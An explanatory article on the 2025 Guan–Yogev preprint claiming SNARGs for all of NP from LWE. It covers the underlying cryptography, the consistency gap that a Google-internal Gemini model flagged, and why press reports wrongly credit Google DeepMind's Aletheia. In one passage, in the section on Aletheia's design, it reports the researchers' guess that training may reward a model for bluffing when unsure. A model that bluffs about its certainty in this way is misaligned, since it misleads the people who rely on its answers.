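# The cryptography error attributed to Google DeepMind's Aletheia (February 2026)

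## What the cryptography preprint claimed

In "SNARGs for NP from LWE", a preprint posted to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 26 December 2025, Ziyi Guan of EPFL and Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University claimed a result that cryptographers had wanted for decades. A Gemini model used as a reviewer inside Google flagged a gap between one of the paper's definitions and the construction meant to satisfy it. The cryptographers Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin confirmed that the gap was fatal to the main theorem, and Guan and Yogev agreed and withdrew the claim. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe the episode in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, in a section that Guan and Yogev co-wrote. Press reports credit Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia with finding the gap. The archive now lists a narrower version of the paper as Guan and Yogev (2025), *Micali's SNARG, Function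 Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*.

### A short message in place of a long check

A SNARG, or succinct non-interactive argument, is a single short message that convinces a verifier that a statement is true. Woodruff and colleagues give the example of a phone that offloads a heavy computation to an untrusted cloud server. Suppose the server has to work out whether a hospital can roster its staff for a year under a million separate rules, and it answers yes. The phone could download the roster and check it against every rule, but that is a lot of work for a phone. With a SNARG, the server sends a message far shorter than the roster, and the phone checks that instead.

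The message is useful only under three conditions. Completeness means that a company with a valid roster can always produce a message that the phone accepts. Soundness means that if no valid roster exists, a cheating company can get a message past the phone only with negligible probability, which shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer. Succinctness means that the message, and the time needed to check it, are much smaller than a direct check would require. The system is called an "argument" because soundness holds only against cheaters with realistic computing power. Cryptographers reserve "proof" for systems in which even a cheater with unlimited computing power fails, and most of the difficulty described below comes from that difference.

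Guan and Yogev, in *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, an early-2026 revision of the preprint, write soundness as follows. A setup step publishes parameters $pp$. A cheating prover of bounded size reads them and outputs a message $\pi$. For every false statement $x$, the verifier $V$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[V(pp, x, \pi) = 1] \le \varepsilon$$

for some tiny $\varepsilon$. In this version, which cryptographers call non-adaptive, the false statement is fixed before the parameters appear. Adaptive soundness is harder to achieve, because the cheater may read the parameters first and then pick whichever false statement suits them.

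A SNARG shows only that a roster exists, while a SNARK also shows that the prover knows one. SNARKs are better known, and many blockchains use them to compress thousands of transactions into one small certificate. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a blog post by zkSecurity, which audits such systems, describes SNARGs as a useful stepping stone towards SNARKs.

The rostering question belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, however hard they are to find. An NP problem is a set of pairs $(x, w)$, where $x$ is the instance (the staff and the rules) and $w$ is a witness (a roster that obeys them). A statement is true if at least one witness exists. The standard example is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, can all be satisfied at once. Every NP problem translates into 3SAT, so a SNARG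 for 3SAT is enough for the whole class.

The ambitious part of the claim was "all of NP". SNARGs from LWE already existed for P, the problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, built a version in which nobody can feasibly find two different accepted messages for the same statement. A phone that only has to check the output of an ordinary program needs nothing more. LWE had also yielded SNARGs for part of NP. Jin, Kalai and colleagues (2024), in *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs*, covered the problems in which every false statement can be proved false in propositional logic, with some limits on how long that proof is or how much memory it takes to check. (The first author, Zhengzhong Jin, later confirmed the gap.) But the false statements of an arbitrary NP problem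 are not guaranteed to have proofs of falsity within such limits.

### Noisy equations

LWE stands for learning with errors: the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives a small example with four secret numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Three of the equations are

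$$14s_1 + 15s_2 + 5s_3 + 2s_4 \approx 8$$
$$13s_1 + 14s_2 + 14s_3 + 6s_4 \approx 16$$
$$6s_1 + 10s_2 + 13s_3 + s_4 \approx 3$$

and the answer is $s = (0, 13, 9, 11)$. Substitute it into the first equation and the left side comes to 262, which leaves remainder 7, so the stated 8 is one too high. The second comes to 374, an exact multiple of 17, so the stated 16 is one too low (modulo 17, 16 is the same as −1). The third is exact. The solver doesn't know which equations are off, or in which direction.

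Without the errors, about as many equations as unknowns would be enough to find the answer quickly by Gaussian elimination, which adds and subtracts multiples of equations until the unknowns drop out one by one. When the equations contain errors, each step combines those too, and after a few rounds the noise swamps the information. The best algorithm in Regev's survey takes time exponential in the number of unknowns, and quantum computers do not seem to help.

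A stronger reason to trust LWE comes from Regev (2024), *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, the revised text of a 2005 paper. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances with suitable parameters would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating two standard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. The quantum algorithm would work even on the hardest lattices. Regev also showed that telling noisy equations apart from equations with random right-hand sides is as hard as finding the secret, and cryptographers mostly use LWE in that form.

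Guan and Yogev assumed the sub-exponential form of LWE, which is stronger than the basic form. The basic form assumes that no attacker whose running time grows polynomially with the key length can solve LWE. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) states the sub-exponential form, which assumes that even sub-exponential-time algorithms, classical or quantum, fail. Cryptographers routinely make this stronger assumption, so it weakened the claim only slightly.

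LWE is also a falsifiable assumption, which roughly means that an efficient test can show that somebody has broken it. To test LWE, a challenger chooses a secret, publishes noisy equations, and sees whether anyone sends the secret back. If LWE were weak, a good algorithm could expose the weakness publicly. Nobody has broken it in two decades of trying, which is evidence for the assumption and, as zkSecurity put it, gives researchers a sense of "how true it is."

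### Three earlier routes, each with a drawback

Cryptographers already had three ways to build SNARGs for NP before December 2025. Woodruff and colleagues list the problems with each.

The most efficient constructions are proved secure in the random oracle model. A hash function is a short public program that turns any input into a fixed-length, random-looking output. Proofs in the random oracle model assume that these outputs are truly random. Each new input gets a fresh random output, and nobody can learn anything about it without querying the function on that input. No real program behaves like this, because anyone can read its code. A security proof in the model is therefore a good heuristic for the security of the real system, but not a guarantee.

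Another family of constructions openly relies on non-falsifiable assumptions, typically "knowledge" assumptions that anyone who can produce an object of a certain kind must know a certain secret behind it. These are hard to test because an efficient referee can't inspect what an attacker knows. Such assumptions sometimes fail. Several lattice-based SNARKs relied on the assumption that nobody can produce a valid set of LWE equations without knowing the secret inside them, and researchers had conjectured that these SNARKs would withstand quantum computers. *Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs* (2025) describes a quantum algorithm that produces the equations without the secret, which breaks the knowledge assumption but not LWE itself.

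The remaining route uses indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Sahai and Waters used it in 2014 to give the first SNARG for NP from falsifiable assumptions, in their sub-exponential form. Guan and Yogev note that later work improved the scheme to adaptive soundness but still needed the full power of iO. Known iO constructions are complicated and so slow that zkSecurity classes iO as impossible to implement.

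A 2011 theorem by Gentry and Wichs partly explains why nobody had done better. Security proofs in cryptography are usually reductions, which are procedures that would use any successful cheater as a black box to break the underlying assumption. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reviews the Gentry–Wichs argument against such reductions for SNARGs. The argument starts with an NP problem whose true and false instances are hard to tell apart, and a cheater with unlimited computing power who attaches messages that pass verification to false instances. Because the messages are so short, a lemma guarantees that some such cheater's output looks just like true instances with honest messages, which an efficient program can generate. If that program replaces the cheater, the reduction still breaks the assumption, now with only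 efficient parts. So if the assumption is true, no such reduction exists.

The theorem covers only adaptive cheating, in which the cheater picks its own false instances, and only proofs that treat the cheater as a black box. Other researchers were working at the time on the cases it leaves open. *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), posted eight days after Guan and Yogev's preprint, gives a non-adaptive SNARG for all of NP. Its analysis looks inside the cheater, and its security rests on LWE plus an unproved conjecture about polynomials. *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) followed in June. It also reaches all of NP, under a new assumption that certain statements have no proof in a weak system of arithmetic. Both results come close to what Guan and Yogev claimed to do with LWE alone,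 but each needs an assumption much newer than LWE.

### Kilian's protocol

Their design goes back to 1992, when Joe Kilian showed how a two-part protocol could make arguments short if the prover and the verifier exchange messages.

One is a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), which rewrites a witness as a longer string so that a verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen places. The PCP for 3SAT that Guan and Yogev quote turns an instance of size $n$ into a string of length $n$ up to logarithmic factors. The verifier tosses a little over $\log n$ coins to select a constant number of bits to read. If the statement is true, an honestly written string always passes. If it is false, every string fails with probability at least one half, and repeating the check 100 times with fresh coins reduces a cheater's chance of passing to at most $2^{-100}$. A PCP needs no cryptography or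 unproven assumptions, but the string must be fixed before the verifier chooses which bits to read.

The other part, a vector commitment, prevents the prover from changing the string. Campanelli, Nitulescu and colleagues describe it in *Linear-map Vector Commitments and their Practical Applications* as a tool for committing to a vector and later opening some of its positions efficiently. The classic example is the Merkle tree. The prover hashes every symbol of the string, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To open a position, the prover reveals the symbol and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a string of about a million symbols, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. To open the same position in two different ways, a prover would have to find a collision, two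 inputs with the same hash, which no one can do in practice with a good hash function.

Kilian's protocol then runs like this:

1. The verifier picks a collision-resistant hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes out the PCP string, commits to it and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the PCP coins and sends them.
4. The prover opens the positions that the coins select.
5. The verifier checks the openings against the root, then runs the PCP check on the opened symbols.

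The order matters because the root has already fixed the string by the time the cheater learns which positions the verifier will read. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) states the general result that Kilian's method compiles any PCP for NP into a succinct argument using only collision-resistant hashing. That is a much milder requirement than any in the three routes above. However, the method is interactive, so the verifier has to be online, and the transcript convinces nobody else because an outsider can't know whether the coins were really random.

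### Micali's shortcut, and the trouble with a real hash function

Silvio Micali removed the conversation with the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The prover no longer waits for the verifier's coins. It feeds the statement $x$ and the commitment $cm$ into a hash function $h$ and uses the output as the coins:

$$\rho = h(x, cm)$$

The prover then opens the positions that $\rho$ selects and sends everything in one message. The result is a SNARG whose proofs anyone can verify by recomputing $\rho$ and repeating the checks.

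Unlike in Kilian's protocol, a cheater can now change a symbol of its string, recompute the root, look at the new coins, and try again in private as many times as its computing power allows. In the random oracle model this helps very little, because each attempt gets fresh random coins. If each attempt has a $2^{-100}$ chance of success, even $2^{60}$ attempts give the cheater at most a $2^{-40}$ chance. Micali proved his construction sound in that model. With a real hash function the calculation no longer applies, because a fixed, public program produces the outputs, and a cheater might find commitments whose coins let it cheat successfully.

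Cryptographers know how to rule this out for some protocols. If a three-message protocol is a proof in the strict sense, it is sound even against unlimited computing power. When the statement is false, each first message then has only a tiny set of bad coins that would let the cheater win. With a correlation-intractable hash function, no efficient attacker can find an input whose output falls in that input's bad set. Researchers have constructed such functions from LWE for many kinds of bad set.

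The method fails for Kilian's protocol because it is only an argument. A 256-bit commitment can take $2^{256}$ values, while a million-bit string can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, so a typical commitment corresponds to an enormous number of different strings. For almost any coins, some of those strings would pass the check. An efficient cheater can't find them, since that would mean finding collisions. But because they exist, almost all coins count as bad, and a hash function can't avoid outputting them.

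Guan and Yogev cite Bartusek and colleagues, who in 2019 constructed a peculiar collision-resistant hash function. If the prover commits with it, Micali's SNARG is insecure whatever hash function supplies the coins. No security proof can therefore succeed if it assumes only that the commitment is collision-resistant. Making Micali's construction work with real components requires a commitment with some special structure and a proof that shows how that structure helps.

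### Shadows and function vector commitments

Guan and Yogev's idea was to restore a small bad set by tying the commitment firmly to a little information about the string, even though it can't be tied to the whole string. They introduced one new component to supply that information and another to tie the commitment to it. This description follows their 2026 revision, which kept both ideas.

The information is the PCP's shadow, a short digest $z$ of a PCP string from which one can work out what the PCP verifier would decide. A randomized algorithm $F$ computes the shadow as $z = F(x, \Pi; \gamma)$, where $\Pi$ is the string and $\gamma$ is the shadow randomness. A second algorithm, the decider $D$, takes the shadow and the verifier's coins $\rho$ and outputs accept or reject. A complete table of the verifier's verdicts would also work, but it would need one entry for every outcome of the coins,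 which makes it slightly longer than $n$. The shadow has to be shorter than $n$, so it must compress the verdicts, and in general it may sometimes be wrong.

When the statement is false, it must meet two conditions. Correctness requires that, for any string and any coins, the decider agree with the real verifier except with small probability over $\gamma$. Sparsity requires that, for every possible shadow, the decider accept on only a small fraction of coins. Sparsity restores the small bad set, since few values of $\rho$ are dangerous once $z$ is fixed.

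Guan and Yogev argue that a digest this short is compatible with what many complexity theorists believe, that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in $n$. If a string much shorter than $n$ could certify that a formula has a solution, one could beat that bound by trying all such strings. They argue that a shadow is not such a certificate, because nobody can check that a prover computed it with the prescribed randomness. Someone who tries all short strings may find one that makes the decider accept even though it is not the shadow of any PCP string.

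The function vector commitment extends an existing tool, the somewhere statistically binding hash, which has a secret position $i$ built into its public parameters. The hash is far shorter than the message, yet it fixes the $i$-th symbol even against a cheater with unlimited computing power, and someone with a trapdoor can read that symbol off the hash. Guan and Yogev replaced the secret position with a secret function $f$. Their commitment fixes the value of $f$ on the committed string, and someone with the trapdoor can recover that value. This is possible because the output of $f$, like a single symbol, is short enough to fit in the commitment. For the SNARG, $f$ is the algorithm that computes the shadow, so the commitment fixes the shadow.

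The parameters must also hide $f$, because $f$ contains the shadow randomness $\gamma$. A cheater who knew $\gamma$ could look for a string on which the shadow gives the wrong verdict. Guan and Yogev hide $f$ with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, and which cryptographers can build from LWE. The prover computes a shadow of its own string without seeing the shadow or $\gamma$.

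Suppose a cheater gets a false statement accepted. Its commitment determines a shadow $z$, and its coins are $\rho = h(x, cm)$. If the decider accepts on $z$ and $\rho$, the coins are in the small bad set for that commitment, which the correlation-intractable hash function makes infeasible. If the decider rejects although the real verifier accepts, the cheater has hit one of the rare cases in which the shadow is wrong. Those cases depend on $\gamma$, so to find them reliably the cheater would have to learn something about $\gamma$ through the encryption.

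In the December version, LWE seemed to be the only assumption needed. The PCP needs no assumption, the hash function follows from LWE, and Woodruff and colleagues describe the original function vector commitment as lattice-based. This was the basis for the paper's title and for its theorem that the sub-exponential hardness of LWE alone gives a SNARG for all of NP. The gap that the Gemini model flagged was in consistency, the third condition in the definition of a shadow. The cheater in this argument reveals only the few symbols of its string that the verifier requests, and many strings contain those same symbols. Consistency governs how the shadows of such strings must agree.

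## Who found the error, and when

Guan announced a bug in the preprint a week after the Cryptology ePrint Archive received it. Google's part in the discovery became widely known only in early February, when Woodruff and colleagues posted their case studies. At about the same time, Google DeepMind released a paper about Aletheia, followed by a blog post about both that paper and the case studies. At least one news site later credited Aletheia with the cryptography finding, although Google's own documents indicate that a different system was responsible.

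### One week in public

The archive's record shows that it received Guan and Yogev's paper on 26 December 2025, which rules out the autumn 2025 date given by at least one blog. The record also lists eight revisions, the latest from 27 September 2026, so readers now have to open the version history to see what cryptographers were reading in December.

The best source for the following weeks is Nicolas Mohnblatt, who wrote the zkSecurity post. He recalls that Guan announced the result on X on 29 December and that cryptographers celebrated it. On 2 January she reported a bug that she and Yogev did not know how to fix, and on 20 January she announced the revised paper. Mohnblatt links to Guan's three posts without dating them, so the dates given here are worked out from the post numbers, which encode the time of posting. All three posts were made between 10:00 and 16:00 UTC, so the dates are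 the same in Europe and the United States.

| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | ePrint receives the preprint | Archive record |
| 29 December 2025 | Guan announces the result on X | Inferred from the post's number |
| 2 January 2026 | Guan announces the bug | Inferred from the post's number |
| 20 January 2026 | Guan announces the revised paper | Inferred from the post's number |
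| Early February 2026 | Woodruff and colleagues post the case studies | Mohnblatt was discussing them by 10 February |
| 10 February 2026 | The Aletheia paper appears | Submission record |
| 11 February 2026 | Google DeepMind's blog post presents both papers | Date on the post |

Guan, Woodruff and Yogev do not say in their joint case report when the model was run, but they do give the order of events. Google researchers ran the model on the preprint and sent its critique to two outside cryptographers. After both confirmed the flaw, the researchers told Guan and Yogev, who agreed. If Guan's post of 2 January came out of that exchange, the whole sequence took place within seven days that included New Year's Day. Guan and Yogev may instead have already noticed the problem themselves, but that would be hard to reconcile with the report they co-wrote.

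Google's role was not widely known for about another month. Mohnblatt had followed the story in January and thought it was over, then came across the Google paper by chance and was surprised to see Guan and Yogev among its authors. This suggests Guan's January posts did not credit a model, or not prominently.

### Google's description of the model

In the case report, Guan, Woodruff and Yogev call the reviewer only "a Google-internal LLM". Elsewhere in the paper, Woodruff and colleagues say their default model is an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, and the case report lists no exception. Google built Deep Think, a reasoning mode, to follow several lines of thought in parallel. Its accuracy tends to rise when operators give it more computing time on a hard question.

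A second clue involves STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Guan, Woodruff and Yogev mention that Google had recently used the same reviewing approach to give early feedback to authors submitting there. In their blog post of 11 February 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni say that an advanced version of Deep Think helped with the STOC papers. They also credit an advanced version with the case studies as a group.

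So Deep Think is very probably the right product line, but the exact version is much less clear because Google had several at the time. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Aletheia, compares a Deep Think from July 2025 with one from January 2026, and mentions a base model in between, used for the paper's own research results. The review of the preprint must have taken place in the last days of December or on the first two days of January, and could have used any of these models or another one. As zkSecurity points out, Google has not made the specific model available.

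### The case for Aletheia, and why it fails

Crediting Aletheia is an understandable mistake, because "a Google-internal LLM" could loosely describe it. Aletheia was an internal Google system built on Deep Think. It was already running between 2 and 9 December 2025, when Feng and colleagues used it to work on 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The people who built Aletheia do not claim that it found the error. Feng and colleagues include a table that classifies every AI-assisted result in their paper. It covers four Erdős problems and a generalisation of one of them, and papers on eigenweights (constants that arise in arithmetic geometry), arithmetic volumes, independence polynomials and the running time of certain decision algorithms. The table includes no cryptography result and no case of finding a mistake in somebody else's paper. The paper does not mention SNARGs.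 When Feng and colleagues revised it in March, they added results from a mathematics challenge, but their abstract still listed no milestone in cryptography. They wrote the paper to show what their agent can do, so they are very unlikely to have left out a fatal flaw it had found in a celebrated result.

Each group also treats the other's paper as separate work. Feng and colleagues cite the case studies under related work, as examples of AI-assisted research in fields close to mathematics. Woodruff and colleagues call the work of Feng's group concurrent and independent, and their bibliography lists two of that group's papers, one on the Erdős problems and one on Aletheia. The two author lists that Luong and Mirrokni print have no name in common. The groups were still connected, since Woodruff and colleagues thank several of Aletheia's developers for their work on Deep Think, and the blog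 post has one author from each paper.

The groups did work together later in February, on a set of ten research-level problems called FirstProof. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists Woodruff and Mirrokni as co-authors but still distinguishes the two systems. Aletheia worked through the problems without human help. Woodruff and a colleague, Aryan Mokhtari, separately solved one of the ten by manually guiding the public version of Deep Think, sampling its answers and combining the best ones. The paper covers their work under a separate heading and calls it "not strictly autonomous". Woodruff is also the Google co-author of the case report, so he was well placed to know which system had read the preprint.

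Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short log of who asked what and which system answered, and print cards for three papers. According to the card for the paper on independence polynomials, for example, Deep Think proved a first inequality and Aletheia outlined the proof of a harder extension. The case report has no card, and a two-line one would have prevented the confusion.

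### How Aletheia differs from the reviewer

Aletheia starts from a problem and tries to produce a solution. It has three parts, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model:

1. The Generator reads the problem and writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier checks the candidate in ordinary mathematical language, without a formal proof checker.
3. If the Verifier approves, the candidate becomes the output. If it finds small faults, the Reviser repairs the candidate and sends it back to be checked again. If it finds a critical flaw, the Generator starts over.

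Aletheia repeats the loop until the Verifier approves a solution. If it reaches a preset limit on attempts first, it returns nothing. It can also search the web, mainly to avoid citing papers that do not exist.

Feng and colleagues separated the Verifier from the Generator because they had noticed that a model often detects a flaw in a finished answer that it missed while writing it, provided the check is kept apart from the long working that led to the answer. They guess that training may reward a model for bluffing when it is unsure, or that pages of reasoning in favour of a wrong conclusion may make that conclusion look likely.

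The case report used a simpler set-up for a different task. The Google researchers gave the model a finished paper by other people and prompted it to write a review, then criticise its own review twice. The number of rounds was fixed in advance. Guan, Woodruff and Yogev describe no separate verifying agent and no web search, and the final output was a list of objections for humans to judge.

Both are based on the idea that a model should check its output before anyone relies on it. Luong and Mirrokni write that the case studies build on "similar agentic reasoning ideas". In the published work, Aletheia's Verifier reads only what the Generator has written, though its job is similar enough to a referee's that a journalist might picture it reading the preprint. When the team wanted a referee-style check on Aletheia's FirstProof answers, it used Gemini 3 Deep Think instead of Aletheia's own loop,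 with a prompt that told the model to act as a peer reviewer for a leading journal.

Feng and colleagues tested how much Aletheia's loop adds by giving plain Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. With the same base model and about twice the computing per problem, Deep Think got 8 of them. It also failed on all three prompts behind the eigenweights paper. The comparison is somewhat biased toward Aletheia, since the team picked the problems from Aletheia's successes, but it shows that the two systems can give different results on the same question. Readers can therefore infer little about the reviewer's reliability from Aletheia's record, or about Aletheia from the cryptography finding. Nobody has reported running Aletheia on the preprint.

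### How a news report merged the two papers

The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* opens by crediting Aletheia with three results: a maths paper produced without human help, the refutation of a conjecture that had stood for ten years, and the discovery of a flaw in cryptography that specialists had overlooked. Only the maths paper comes from the work on Aletheia. The model that Woodruff and colleagues used disproved the conjecture, which came from a 2015 paper on allocating items that arrive one at a time. They report this result in the section just before the cryptography case.

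Feng and colleagues say that Aletheia produced all the mathematical content of the eigenweights paper without human intervention, but that human authors wrote the final text. They insisted on this because only a person can be accountable for everything in a paper, as an author must be.

The Decoder gets most of this right further down. The article says that humans wrote the final versions, introduces the case studies as a separate paper, and attributes the cryptography finding to "the model". Readers could work out from these details that the opening is wrong, but not if they see only the first paragraph, whether in the article or as a summary elsewhere.

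The misattribution probably started with the blog post. Luong and Mirrokni present both papers there under one title, and Aletheia is the only system in the post with a memorable name. They discuss Aletheia under a heading on pure mathematics and mention the cryptography error later, under physics and computer science, in half a sentence with a pointer to the section of the case studies that describes it. A writer summarizing the post in an opening line could easily miss that separation.

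The error was a mismatch within the paper's mathematics. The Decoder's article makes a smaller slip by describing it as a mismatch between a theoretical definition and "the actual technical implementation", which could mislead readers into thinking it was a software bug.

Mohnblatt's account for zkSecurity, written a day before the blog post and based on the case report, credits Gemini and does not mention Aletheia.

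### "Published" and "missed by experts"

When cryptographers say that a result was "published on ePrint", as Mohnblatt does, they usually mean that its authors uploaded it to the archive, which posts papers without full peer review. The entry for Guan and Yogev's paper is still labeled "Preprint" under publication information. The model did not overturn a result that a journal or conference had checked and accepted.

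The claim that experts missed the error became stronger as it was repeated. Woodruff and colleagues say only that the error had escaped initial human review, without saying whose. The Decoder wrote that human reviewers had missed it "during initial peer review". Peer review normally means that a journal or conference asked specialists to report on a paper, and none of the accounts mentions such a report. Woodruff and colleagues could have meant only checking by the cryptography paper's own authors, comments from their colleagues, and whatever reading other cryptographers did in the first few days.

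Those readers had at most seven days between the archive's receipt of the paper and Guan's announcement of the bug, or four if they learned of the paper from her post on X. They actually had less time than that, because the model's review and the outside check had to come before the announcement. For comparison, peer review in mathematics usually takes more than a year, according to Feng and colleagues. Many cryptographers evidently heard about the result and were excited by it, but there is no record of how many tried to verify the construction line by line between Christmas and New Year.

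"Missed by experts" is still true of two experts, Guan and Yogev themselves, who knew the construction better than anyone. For everyone else, the dates show only that nobody had publicly reported the flaw within a week. A human reader might have found it later. Luong and Mirrokni count the episode as "course-correcting the field". That is generous for a claim that had stood for seven days, although an early correction may have spared other researchers from building on it.

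## The error: a property the construction did not have

The error is in Section 4 of the preprint, where Guan and Yogev define a PCP with "shadow soundness" and then build one. The definition and the security proof both required a certain kind of agreement between shadows for every value of the shadow randomness, but the construction provided it only for nearly every value. Woodruff and colleagues call the stronger property perfect consistency and the weaker one imperfect or statistical consistency.

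### The definition of shadow soundness

Guan and Yogev impose the conditions only for false statements, since those are the ones a cheater wants accepted. Let $x$ be a false statement and $\Pi$ any string a cheater might write. The verifier's coins $\rho$ select a set of positions $Q$, and the verifier reads only the symbols there, which form its local view $\Pi[Q]$. The output $V^{\Pi}(x,\rho)$ is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.

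As before, $z = F(x,\Pi;\gamma)$ is the string's shadow, computed with the shadow randomness $\gamma$. The decider $D$ takes $x$, $z$ and $\rho$ as input, but not the string, and also outputs 1 or 0.

Correctness limits how often the decider gets the verdict wrong. For every string $\Pi$ and all coins $\rho$,

$$\Pr_{\gamma}\left[V^{\Pi}(x,\rho) \neq D(x, F(x,\Pi;\gamma), \rho)\right] \le \varepsilon_c$$

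$\gamma$ is drawn at random only after the string and the coins are fixed. For each choice of string and coins, a small share of the values of $\gamma$ may lead to a wrong verdict.

Sparsity limits how many coins the decider accepts. For every $z$ in a set that contains all possible shadows,

$$\Pr_{\rho}\left[D(x,z,\rho)=1\right] \le \varepsilon_s$$

In the early-2026 revision, $\varepsilon_s$ is one half for a single check. Guan and Yogev repeat the check $(\log n)^2$ times with fresh coins, and the decider accepts only if every repetition passes. For an instance of size one million, this reduces $\varepsilon_s$ to roughly $2^{-400}$ of the coins.

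Consistency concerns two strings that look the same to the verifier. For every $\gamma$, all coins $\rho$, and every pair of strings with $\Pi[Q]=\Pi'[Q]$, the revision requires

$$D(x, F(x,\Pi;\gamma), \rho) = D(x, F(x,\Pi';\gamma), \rho)$$

This condition is not probabilistic. The real verifier satisfies its own version automatically, because it reads only the positions in $Q$, so it cannot distinguish the two strings. The decider, however, uses a digest of the whole string, which can depend on symbols the verifier never read.

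Any shadow that satisfies correctness also satisfies a weak, statistical form of consistency. If two strings share a local view, the verifier gives the same verdict on both. The decider matches that verdict on each string except with probability $\varepsilon_c$, so its two answers agree except with probability at most $2\varepsilon_c$. The consistency condition is stronger only because it requires agreement for every $\gamma$, which the December construction did not guarantee.

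### Every value or nearly every value

Woodruff and colleagues describe the original condition, Property 3 of Definition 4.1, in terms of the shadows themselves. Two proofs with the same local view had to produce identical shadows for every choice of randomness. In symbols, for every such pair,

$$\text{for every } \gamma: \quad F(x,\Pi;\gamma) = F(x,\Pi';\gamma)$$

The construction in Section 4.3 of the preprint achieved only

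$$\Pr_{\gamma}\left[F(x,\Pi;\gamma) = F(x,\Pi';\gamma)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

for some small $\delta$. Woodruff and colleagues give no figure for $\delta$. They say only that the shadows would match with high probability and that there could be bad values of $\gamma$ for which they differed.

"Identical shadows" is a stricter condition than the one in the revision, which requires only identical decisions. The decider uses no randomness of its own, so identical shadows always lead to identical decisions, but different shadows can also lead to the same decision.

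Taken literally, the stronger wording is too strong to be useful. Suppose that two outcomes of the coins send the verifier to two sets of positions that do not overlap. For any strings $A$ and $B$, let $C$ be a string that copies $A$ on one set and $B$ on the other. $C$ shares one local view with $A$ and another with $B$, so all three must have the same shadow. Every string therefore has the same shadow, which gives the decider no information about how the verifier would treat a particular string.

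The revision's wording avoids this problem by allowing two shadows to differ as long as they lead to the same decision on the coins for which the local views match. Woodruff and colleagues paraphrase the original definition instead of quoting it, so the December text may already have had this meaning, or Guan and Yogev may have weakened the condition in the revision. They also write of "valid proofs", which probably means strings that a cheater could use, since a false statement has no valid proof in the usual sense. None of this changes the error, because both versions require agreement for every $\gamma$.

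Suppose, as an invented example, that $\gamma$ has 10 bits, and therefore 1,024 possible values, and that a certain pair of strings agrees for 1,023 of them. The pair agrees with probability about 99.9% when $\gamma$ is drawn at random, but perfect consistency still fails because it allows no exceptions.

A real scheme would use more bits and could have a far smaller share of bad values. Cryptographers routinely accept tiny error probabilities, and both correctness and sparsity allow them. The problem is that the 99.9% figure applies when someone chooses the pair of strings before drawing $\gamma$. In the security proof, $\gamma$ comes first, and the cheater chooses its string after seeing parameters that contain $\gamma$ in encrypted form.

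Different pairs can also have different bad values. The example extends to 1,024 pairs, each with its own bad value, so that every value of $\gamma$ is bad for exactly one pair. Each pair still agrees 99.9% of the time. But whichever $\gamma$ the setup draws, one pair disagrees, and a cheater can look for it. Even a cheater that picked a pair at random 1,024 times would have about a 63% chance of picking that pair at least once.

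If only a negligible share of values are bad, a cheater would take too long to find one by blind trial and error. A security proof also has to cover cheaters whose choice of string depends on the parameters in an unforeseen way. The encryption of $\gamma$ is supposed to make such a choice useless, but the proof has to show this, and Guan and Yogev needed perfect consistency for that step.

### The step that needed perfect consistency

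Woodruff and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in the soundness argument that, once a prover opened a commitment, the underlying shadow was unique and well defined. The proof in Guan and Yogev's revision shows in detail the role such an assumption plays. It covers shadows with randomness in general, although their new shadow uses none.

The proof begins with a substitution. In the formal construction, the published parameters hide a dummy function that always outputs zeros. The proof replaces it with the shadow function for the false statement $x$, using a freshly drawn $\gamma$. An efficient cheater can't tell which function the parameters hide, so its success rate barely changes. (This is also why soundness is non-adaptive: the proof has to know $x$ before it can put the shadow function for $x$ into the parameters.)

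Suppose the cheater's message is accepted. The message contains the opened symbols $a$ in the positions $Q$ and a commitment, which fixes a shadow $z$. Except with small probability, some string $\Pi$ has both that shadow and those symbols. If the decider accepts on $z$ and the coins $\rho$, sparsity and the correlation-intractable hash function rule out the forgery.

If the decider rejects, it disagrees with the verifier about $\Pi$. By correctness, this happens for only a small share of the values of $\gamma$, so the cheater has revealed information about $\gamma$. The proof is meant to show that this information can be used to attack the encryption. A reduction lists all the values of $\gamma$ for which the decider would be wrong about $\Pi$ and picks one at random. In the invented example with 1,024 values, suppose the list contains 10. Whenever the cheater succeeds in this way, the guess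 is right one time in 10, while the encryption should limit any guesser to about one in 1,024. A cheater that succeeded often enough would therefore break the encryption.

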